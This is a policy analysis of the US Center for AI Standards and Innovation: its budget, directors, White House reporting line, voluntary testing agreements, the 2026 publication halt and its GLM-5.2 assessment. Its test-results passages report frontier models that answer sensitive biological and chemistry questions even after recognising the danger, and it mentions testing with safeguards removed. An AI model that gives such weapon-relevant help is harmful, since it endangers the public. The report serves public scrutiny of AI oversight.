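| Construction and repairs | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 0 | 663.2 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 |

NIST's total funding rose by 60 percent, but nearly all of the increase was earmarks. Funding for laboratory research, which includes the AI work, fell by 1.5 percent. Neither the budget request, which suggested a far deeper cut, nor the final total showed this small decrease.

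The amount an agency commits can also differ substantially from its appropriation. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, Congress appropriated $51.0 million for AI work across the agency in fiscal 2025, and NIST committed $38.2 million of it. For 2026 the appropriation was $56.0 million, but NIST planned to commit $70.0 million, using money left over from earlier. Between the two years, NIST's AI work grew by 10 percent measured by appropriations and 83 percent measured by commitments.

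### What the US center receives

Congress addressed the center's share for fiscal 2026 in an explanatory statement, a document that accompanies the appropriations law and sets out how agencies should divide the totals. According to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million was for expanding those efforts through the center. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the center less and still complied.

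The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which advances money to federal agencies to update their technology. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million by splitting the loan evenly between 2025 and 2026. The even split is an approximation. NIST's 2025 accounts show a $4.3 million transfer for IT modernization from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. If that was the first installment, more than half the loan was left for 2026.

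For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $27 million for the center, an $11 million base plus a $16 million expansion. Gates and Szakal's June 2026 *NIST Budget Update* puts the total at $28 million. The formal submission treats about $0.9 million of the year's increase in AI funding as an inflation adjustment across NIST's AI work, while the later slides seem to attribute the entire increase to the center.

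The expansion is the only program increase in NIST's request. The request also proposed to end federal support for a $175 million network that helps small manufacturers, and to cut $52.9 million from basic measurement science and $29.5 million from quantum research. An administration that wanted to weaken the center would be unlikely to expand it while cutting other NIST programs. The request is still weak evidence of what the center will receive, since Congress largely ignored the previous one.

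The submission divides the new money into $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. It also sets a target that outsiders can check. With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year by 2029. Without it, NIST expects to publish four in 2027 and five a year by 2029. The center stopped publishing in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with this target.

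### The $55 million mistake

Some writers credited the center with all of NIST's AI money. In *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, Cummings (2026) wrote that the center had "just received its largest funding allocation in history: $55 million", of which $10 million was for its operations and $45 million for research. In *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, on the same website, Almeida (2026) gave the center $10 million but assigned the other $45 million to research that included work by the "AI Safety Institute", as if the institute, which had become the center, were a separate body.

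By contrast, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter urging House appropriators to fund NIST fully, correctly listed the center's $10 million as part of the $55 million. The remaining $45 million pays for AI research and measurement elsewhere in NIST. Some of that work may well help the center, but the center's director does not control it.

Readers who believe the $55 million figure will think the center is far better equipped than it is, and if they later read that it gets $10 million, they could wrongly conclude that it lost 82 percent of its budget. If Cummings is right that the center also received $10 million in fiscal 2024 and 2025, its regular appropriation hasn't changed in cash terms since its first full year. The article's other mistake is a reason for some caution about that history.

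### Congress and fiscal 2027

Congress has not yet decided how much the center will receive in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 32 to 28 on May 13 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST $1.3 billion, according to Gates and Szakal's June figures. Laboratory research would receive $725.4 million of that, slightly less than even the administration had requested.

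The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. Neither that summary nor NIST's table of the House bill has a separate line for the center. The center's funding can't be inferred from the agency totals, because the administration's request raised the center's budget while cutting NIST's.

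Agencies are currently running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds them near the previous year's level. It expires on December 11. In November, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the final amounts as unsettled, so the $27 million remains a request. If Congress keeps extending the stopgap, the center will stay near $10 million just as its loan runs out. That would be a third less than the $15 million of 2026, without any vote for a cut.

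Congress is also arguing about how much to authorize. The bill that the House science committee advanced in June would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, less than the administration requested for 2027. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient. According to Roll Call, he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needs.

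Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the low figure to a rule that a bill cannot allocate more to an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. Transformer's sources said the amendments were stopped before anyone formally introduced them, which differs from Roll Call's account. Either way, the $20 million probably reflects the rule more than any judgment about what the work costs. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million.

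Support for more money extends to the White House. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told lawmakers the center would benefit from more resources.

### One-eighth or one-sixth

In November 2026 the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, put the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A few months earlier, Transformer had written that UK AISI had "almost six times" the center's funding. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counted only the $10 million appropriation, while Transformer added half of the loan to reach $15 million. The center did not lose money relative to Britain between the two articles.

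The arithmetic suggests that UK AISI's budget is $80 million to $90 million a year. For example, $85 million would be 8.5 times $10 million and 5.7 times $15 million, which fits both descriptions. If Congress granted the full $27 million, the ratio would drop to about three.

The Institute for Progress calculates that if the United States devoted the same share of its total budget to its center as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year, 57 times the center's $15 million. The comparison is useful for judging how much each government prioritizes the work, but testing a model costs about the same whichever government pays, so a larger country does not necessarily need a larger laboratory.

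None of these ratios can show whether the UK AISI's budget was cut when it was renamed. The name changed in February 2025, about six weeks before the end of the British financial year, so the right comparison is between its spending in 2024–25 and in 2025–26. A budget of more than $80 million in 2026 makes a drastic cut implausible, but is compatible with a moderate rise or fall. Analysts who convert British figures into dollars also have to account for the exchange rate, because a stronger pound raises the dollar figure even if the budget in pounds stays the same.

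### Money against tasks

For most people worried about AI, the important comparison is between the center's budget and its workload. The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the tasks assigned to the center by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2025 announcement and the administration's AI Action Plan the following month. A "limited" center, with $26 million a year, would write baseline standards and run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the gravest risks, but would leave many secondary tasks undone. An "equipped" center, with $84 million a year, could complete all the assigned tasks.

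| Annual funding | Status | Share of $26 million | Share of $84 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriated for 2026, as a ceiling | 38% | 12% |
| $15 million | 2026 appropriation plus half the loan | 58% | 18% |
| $20 million | Authorization in the House science committee's bill | 77% | 24% |
| $27 million | Requested for 2027 | 104% | 32% |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 385% | 119% |

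On these estimates, the center can afford a little over half of a minimal program and less than a fifth of its full list. The administration's request would almost exactly cover the minimal program. But the Institute for Progress notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models markedly better at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own.

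The cost model starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, roughly NIST's own ratio of internal running costs to salaries, to reach about $350,000 per person. The researchers then assigned staff to each task after speaking with members of leading AI evaluation organizations and looking at the size of similar bodies, including UK AISI. For the equipped center, they arrived at these costs:

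- **Developing evaluations and standards:** $24.6 million
- **Monitoring the field and running evaluations:** $13.7 million
- **Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries:** $10.2 million
- **Bringing outside experts into government:** $3.5 million

These add up to $52 million. The model then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and 10 percent for other overhead. It then adds another 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. These steps bring the total to between $74 million and $79 million. The published total is "up to $84 million", so it must include something more, perhaps the center's leadership.

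The model's cost per person looks reasonable against NIST's budget request, though this is only a partial check. NIST requested $16.05 million and 34 new positions at the center, or about $472,000 per position, while the model's percentages imply about $456,000. NIST plans to pay its new scientists between $144,000 and $169,000, less than the model assumes, but to spend more per person on other things such as contracts and equipment.

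The number of people is much more uncertain, and the total depends mainly on it. A shortfall against "all assigned tasks" matters only to the extent that the tasks are necessary, and the Institute for Progress acknowledges that the Action Plan recommends them without making them legally binding. Some, such as hackathons and promoting American standards abroad, are peripheral to safety testing. Using UK AISI as a guide to staffing also makes the estimate partly circular, because a center modeled on the British institute will appear to need a similar budget. The Institute for Progress is also campaigning for more funding, and it consulted people who work in AI evaluation, who might be inclined to think their field needs more staff.

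Several assumptions could make the estimate too high. The multiplier of 1.8 already covers some running costs, so the extra allowances for overhead and computing may count part of them twice. Other agencies could share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The task list dates from 2025, so it doesn't reflect Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the lead on classified cyber benchmarking.

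Other assumptions push the estimate down. One is that a test will last many years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic because new AI models keep mastering old tests, and frequent rebuilding would add to the largest item in the budget. The Institute for Progress also says research on hidden backdoors and on resistance to attacks could use far more people than it included in the estimate.

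Drift requires the gap between a policy and its problem to widen over time, so even a perfect estimate for one year would not establish it. If the center's original tasks would have cost $26 million in 2024, when it had $10 million, then coverage fell from 38 percent to 18 percent by 2026, which is substantial drift even though funding rose. But if those tasks would have cost $56 million, coverage was already 18 percent in 2024, and the center was underfunded throughout but did not drift. The Institute for Progress did not estimate the cost of the original tasks in 2024, so its figures support a claim of underfunding much better than a claim of retreat.

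### Spending outside the budget line

A budget line can also misrepresent how much work a government is doing. The most obvious gap is classified spending. If the NSA hires people to test models' cyber capabilities, the cost goes into a secret budget. An observer who follows only NIST would see no increase in spending on AI testing, even if the government as a whole were spending several times as much.

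Other agencies can also support the center without adding to its appropriation. According to the Institute for Progress, they can buy evaluation work from the center or lend it staff while continuing to pay their salaries. The institute considers such arrangements too small to sustain even a limited center, but they could matter a lot to an office with $10 million.

NIST can also move money. The Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70 percent of the main laboratory account, an amount many times the center's budget. How much of that they could give the center is less clear, because the 2026 explanatory statement set the center's share at "up to" $10 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the 2026 law gives that statement formal effect over how agencies allocate funds.

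Conversion creates the opposite problem, because the money stays under the same heading but pays for different work. NIST's 2027 request would fund testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also analysis of Chinese models and evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The request sets aside $5 million for those evaluations but does not divide the $11 million for rapid testing between American and foreign systems. Managers could spend most of that $11 million on Chinese models and test fewer American ones before release. The center's budget would still have more than doubled, so a researcher who compared only the totals would record an expansion of safety work.

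## Staff, leadership and reporting lines

Records of an institute's staff and management are better evidence than its budget of whether it can attract people able to test frontier models, and of who can overrule them once they have a result. But these records are scattered, and each kind can mislead in its own way.

| What to count | Where to look | Common trap |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Institutes' own websites, budget requests | Visiting researchers may be missing, or administrators included |
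| Departures | News reports, staff members' own announcements | Only well-known people attract notice |
| Length of a vacancy | Dated official statements | An acting head may be doing the whole job |
| Who appoints and dismisses the head | Laws, official statements | The person with the formal power may not have made the decision |
| To whom staff report | Organization charts, mandates | Informal instructions leave no public record |

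At the US center, the payroll may be smaller than the team doing the work, because NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to join as guest researchers as well as through federal hiring.

### The dismissals of 2025

The center had seven executives by the spring of 2024, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They included Elizabeth Kelly, the director, and Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. Kelly left in early February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump's inauguration. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) said her departure left the center's direction open.

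Two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted", and Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for". Probationary employees are usually in their first year or two and have weaker job protection, so cutting them affects new fields most, whether or not anybody intends it to. The institute was about a year old, so much of its staff was probably on probation, as were many of the AI experts elsewhere in the government. The government had hired 250 of these experts by October 2024, in a recruitment drive that Lawfare considered to be in jeopardy.

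But some of Bloomberg's sources had said that officials hadn't decided how many people to dismiss. On March 3, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 2 percent of the agency's staff. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS Act, and that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same two totals.

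Neither outlet said how many of the 73 worked at the institute. Based on the figures, at most 31 did, and none of those were testers. This count excludes people who resigned because they expected to be fired, so the institute could have lost more staff. But the February reports described only a plan, and the institute clearly survived. In mid-2026, two sources told Transformer that the center was testing frontier models as it always had, and Christiano was still head of AI safety.

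### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. Burns lost the job almost at once, and there are two accounts of why.

Transformer wrote that the White House stepped in to remove Burns after four days. MeriTalk, relaying a Washington Post report, said the White House acted after realizing Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its technology. According to the Commerce Department, as reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through onboarding when the department decided to appoint Chris Fall instead. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

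If the department simply preferred Fall, this was little more than a clumsy appointment. If the White House vetoed Burns over a past employer, the consequences are wider, because only a few companies build frontier models. Many of the people best qualified to test those models have worked for one of these companies, so each quarrel between a company and the administration would shrink the pool of candidates. Nobody in either account objected to Burns's technical judgment or to testing itself. The episode is therefore evidence about who controls the post, but little evidence about whether the government wanted the tests done.

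Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. That is possible, but the department's statement in April, as Mitchell quoted it, introduced Fall as "the next Director" and did not mention a time limit. Johnson noted in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department did not explain the circumstances.

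Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as the center's acting director. Sixteen weeks later, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center still had no permanent head. The missed date is more informative than the resignation because the department had set that date itself. But it doesn't establish that anyone wants the post empty, since good candidates may be reluctant to take a job that its last two holders kept for four days and three months.

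Six of the seven people listed in NIST's June 2025 leadership changes were serving in an acting capacity (NIST, 2025), so an acting title is not a warning sign by itself. Raman's other duties are a better reason for concern, because the center shares its head with an agency of about 3,400 people.

### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026, news reports suggested that the center's management was moving out of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked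 to report informally to a White House office.

All the sources are anonymous, but the two reports seem to rest on different people, so the general direction is fairly well supported. The details are not well supported, because one report describes three officials changing offices and the other describes an entire center informally answering to someone new.

The center's published mandate reflects neither version. NIST lists Kratsios's office among several bodies the center is to "coordinate" with, alongside the Defense and Energy Departments. An observer relying on official documents would conclude that the reporting line had not changed. This is an unusual kind of decoupling, since political control may be stronger than the formal structure indicates.

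The date of the change is also uncertain. According to Reuters, a senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would be around April. Burns lost the job in April, and in June the administration decided to stop the center from publishing its assessments. The October plan cannot have caused either event, though all three could come from the same wish for closer control.

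Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. The White House has policies to defend and companies it wants to see succeed, so testers who report to it have a reason to soften bad news. The center's past independence was limited, since it has always belonged to a department run by a cabinet member and no statute protects its director. But its results passed through a scientific agency before reaching anyone with a political stake in them, which gave it some distance.

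One argument for the move is that the center's distance from decision-makers achieved little. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reported that the center had apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but the results seemed to have little influence on the outcome. Senior White House staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders had more influence. A White House official told The Information that, because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions. Some outsiders also think proximity could bring the center more prominence and money.

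Both sides could be right, because a center can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to contradict the people who make them. The president might end up better informed, but the public, Congress and foreign governments would have less reason to trust the center's assessments. This would be true even if nobody altered its reports, because they could no longer rule out that someone had.

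The hard case will be a model that the center's staff consider dangerous and the White House wants on the market. If officials delay the release or attach conditions, the staff have gained influence. A release without changes would be harder to interpret, because officials might have considered the warning and honestly disagreed with it. Outsiders would need to see what the staff had written to judge.

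Under the transfer test, nothing is lost if the three officials keep directing tests from a different building. But if they become policy advisers and nobody replaces them, a very small center has lost much of its senior management.

### The British institute

UK AISI is larger, but sources disagree on its size. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the entire workforce at roughly 100 in May. Transformer wrote that the institute had more than three times the staff of the US center. That implies the center has fewer than about 33 people if the British total is 100, and fewer than 50 if it is 150. In either case, the 34 new positions in NIST's 2027 budget request would be a very large expansion.

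The trend in British staff numbers is less certain than the current number. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site and a weak source, lists more than 30 researchers in mid-2024. If that is about right, the technical staff roughly tripled in two years. Two data points cannot show how much of the growth came before or after the renaming in February 2025, but they do make a deep and lasting cut since then unlikely.

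Pay does not obviously explain the British lead. Below the senior leadership, the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, which is almost exactly the top of the standard US federal pay scale. Neither government can match what AI companies pay. According to the New York Times, many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and some described the job as a "tour of duty". Britain can offer a larger team, a bigger budget and more settled management than the United States.

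Britain also handled a tie to Anthropic differently. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in the company and sold his stake after joining. The sale dealt with the financial conflict of interest while allowing the institute to keep him. If the Washington Post's account of Burns's removal is correct, the White House treated past employment as disqualifying in itself.

Adam Beaumont became the institute's interim director in September 2025, seven months after the renaming, and still had that title the following May. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute's research list still includes alignment, control and AI's influence on people, although his appointment could be read as confirming that "security" meant a narrower institute. Beaumont also told the New York Times that a major fear was AI's ability to mimic human behavior,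 which is not typically a concern of signals intelligence.

Government AI testing bodies are close to political leaders in London as well as Washington. UK AISI is part of a government department and advertises its backing from the prime minister's office. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer treats these links as a source of influence, and they weaken any argument that contact with the head of government must corrupt a testing body. The institute has still kept publishing, and it released findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Outsiders can use its published work to check official claims, but only partially, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

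### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, and it reported more than 125 in 2025. This shortfall of at most 11 percent looks more like slow recruitment than retreat.

However, the total overstates the office's size as a safety body. The Commission built the office around an existing directorate, so some of the staff brought their old work with them. Of its five original units, one dealt with regulation and compliance and another with AI safety, while the other three covered robotics research, innovation policy and uses of AI for social benefit. Comparing all 125 staff with UK AISI's therefore doesn't show whether Brussels has more testers than London. The office could also reach 140 by hiring innovation officers, without adding anyone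 who can evaluate a frontier model.

### What headcounts miss

An agency can lose a much larger share of its expertise than of its staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and power grids, is an example. Under Executive Order 14409, it shares responsibility for setting up the classified testing of AI models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reported that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third but forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. If the agency hired enough graduates to restore its old headcount, most of the people who had managed a serious cyberattack would still be gone.

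The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the administration, pointed out that the order does not say how CISA or the National Security Agency will staff the new work. It considers the Treasury, the third agency involved, too inexperienced to lead on AI risks. Staffing matters to the transfer test because an agency that receives a task after losing its specialists is a weak successor, however large it is.

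Departures can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose an institute of 100 people recruits everyone for a two-year tour of duty. Once turnover is steady, about 50 people will leave every year, and a journalist could report a departure nearly every week even if nothing is wrong. Testers with scarce skills can also multiply their pay by moving to a company, which is more tempting when the industry is booming, whatever the government does.

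The Associated Press mentioned departures from the US center without giving a number, so readers can't compare them with a normal rate. Reporters could make such accounts more useful by noting whether the people who left worked on the same subject, whether they left soon after a particular decision, and how long their posts stayed empty. If five biosecurity testers resign in the month after officials suppress a biosecurity finding, higher pay elsewhere probably doesn't explain their departures.

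## Testing agreements and published results

Even a well-funded, fully staffed institute has nothing to test until a developer hands over a model. The US center and UK AISI can't compel companies to do this, so both depend on voluntary agreements. The terms of these agreements determine how much they matter, though news reports tend to count the companies that have signed.

### Terms that matter

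An agreement with five developers does not cover a sixth, and a promise to share "major new models" leaves room to argue about whether an update is major. The timing of a test also determines how its findings can be used. *Pre-deployment testing*, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its public release, lets the developer fix a flaw before anyone can exploit it. Testing after release can still inform customers and officials, but a developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

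Depth of access is harder to see from outside. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for help with a cyberattack mostly learns how good its safeguards are. To find out what the model could do for someone who got around them, the tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off. The tester also needs enough time, because a safeguard that holds for three days of testing might still fail within three weeks.

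The remaining terms concern what happens to the results. If a bad result can't delay a release, testers can only try to persuade the developer. If only the developer and the government see the result, everyone else has to take their word for it.

### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover all frontier companies. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. Since the agreements did not provide for publication, the government could later stop publishing without breaking them.

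On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluations before and after release, as well as joint research. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. Officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memorandums.

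The number of developers under agreement rose from two to five eleven months after "safety" was removed from the center's name. This is good evidence against the view that the renaming had ended the work. It is weaker evidence about the depth of that work, because the announcement did not set out the renegotiated terms, which could have widened or narrowed what the center may test.

The announcement also included a count of more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. This count is better evidence of activity than a list of signatories. But an "evaluation" could take one day or two months, and NIST did not break the total down by year, company or subject. A second count at a later date, using the same definition, would have let observers calculate a rate.

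Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation. The agreements were still publicly known, because NIST had also emailed the opening of the announcement as a bulletin, and removing the web page did not by itself cancel them. Companies also continued to share models with the government. For example, Google said on July 21 that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release, although that does not establish which agency tested it.

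### Executive Order 14409 and the publication halt

Four weeks after the May announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop the classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies.

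The order gives NIST a somewhat larger role than appears in the Congressional Research Service's list of tasks. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, on the benchmarking and the framework for access. But the order does not name NIST among those the NSA's director consults when deciding which models are covered.

The order sets the government's window at "up to 30 days", so a developer that allowed two days would still be within the framework. But the period ends when trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model. If they use it for a month before the public does, the government has had more than 30 days' warning before the public release. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, so an alarming result does not by itself hold back a release.

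The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so this framework would give a developer no reason to submit a model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful to someone designing a pathogen.

On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report, which relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials involved. The center was expected to keep evaluating models internally. According to the Journal's sources, the directive came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also thought the order had given a new group work the center already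 did.

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, objected on June 26. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and noted that the center's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure products. He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted the case for classifying some results, asking only that the center be allowed to publish "to the extent possible".

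The agreements and the new framework compare as follows.

| Term | Agreements of August 2024 | Agreements of May 2026 | Framework under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added | Voluntary, full list of participants undisclosed |
| Timing | Before and after release | Before and after release | Before release to trusted partners |
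| Depth | Access to "major new models" | Safeguards often reduced or removed | Undisclosed |
| Time allowed | Not announced | Not announced | Up to 30 days |
| Power to delay release | None announced | None announced | No mandatory approval |
| Who sees results | No provision for the public | Developers and government experts | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

### The unreleased framework

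The White House said in early August that it had completed the framework on time. It would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results.

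On August 4, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington to review the text of the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described it as the current draft and could not establish whether it was final. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. The government had not clarified whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The framework was still unreleased on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

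The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios reported that the threshold is also classified. The order does not classify the framework, so withholding it was a choice. When Axios asked about this, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

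Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, filed freedom-of-information requests for the documents with four federal bodies on August 7 and sued them on September 1 (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It wants the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new models are already going through the review, which would mean the framework is in use, though a plaintiff's allegation doesn't prove this.

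The NSA has said it wants access to all AI models but has disclosed less about its progress. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in late August that the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. Companies can decline, so the NSA could have far less access than it wants.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies decide, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. They would be less independent of the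 government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, but a second group of specialists could still notice a badly designed test.

### What the center published after the halt

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on June 16, a week after the Journal reported the halt. The center finished assessing it on July 8, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 17. The center must have started this assessment after the order to stop arrived, because Z.ai had not yet released the model, so the halt was incomplete.

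The center concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model of its kind at release, roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also includes scores for American models. The table gives percentage scores for three of the tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
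| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive: solving security puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

These scores are useful public information about the hacking ability of American models, published after officials had reportedly stopped such reports. But the companies had already released these models, at least to selected users. The report includes the scores for comparison and does not describe what the center found in any American model before its release.

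The report also gives a rare view of how much access the center had to each model. For the capability tests, the center ran the American models through cloud services with system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, switched off. It left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so the scores may understate what the models could do with every safeguard removed. The center downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran it on its own servers, so in this exercise the American government had fuller access to the Chinese model than to the American ones.

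The center also tested whether models would answer sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models. The tests show that the center was still examining biological safeguards in July. Because they measured willingness and detail but not accuracy, they do not show whether the center was still measuring how much a model could actually help someone make a weapon.

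The halt may have covered only reports about American models, or officials may have made an exception for a report that showed a Chinese model trailing its American rivals, the kind of publication Budd had defended. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the item displayed under news on the center's page at NIST. The Associated Press statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research", carried by ABC News on November 8, therefore seems about right for the months since July, but not for the whole period since June. The center did not visibly resume publishing after agencies completed the framework in August, which is notable if the pause was meant to last only while they implemented the order.

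On October 28, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center under an agreement from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, and the questions concern knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best about 67 percent. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it.

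A count of the reports on the center's own website would miss DualChem. But Scale, which sells testing services, controlled DualChem's publication. It can decide what to release and when, and it has a commercial reason to present the partnership as a model for more government work, as its head of policy did to FedScoop.

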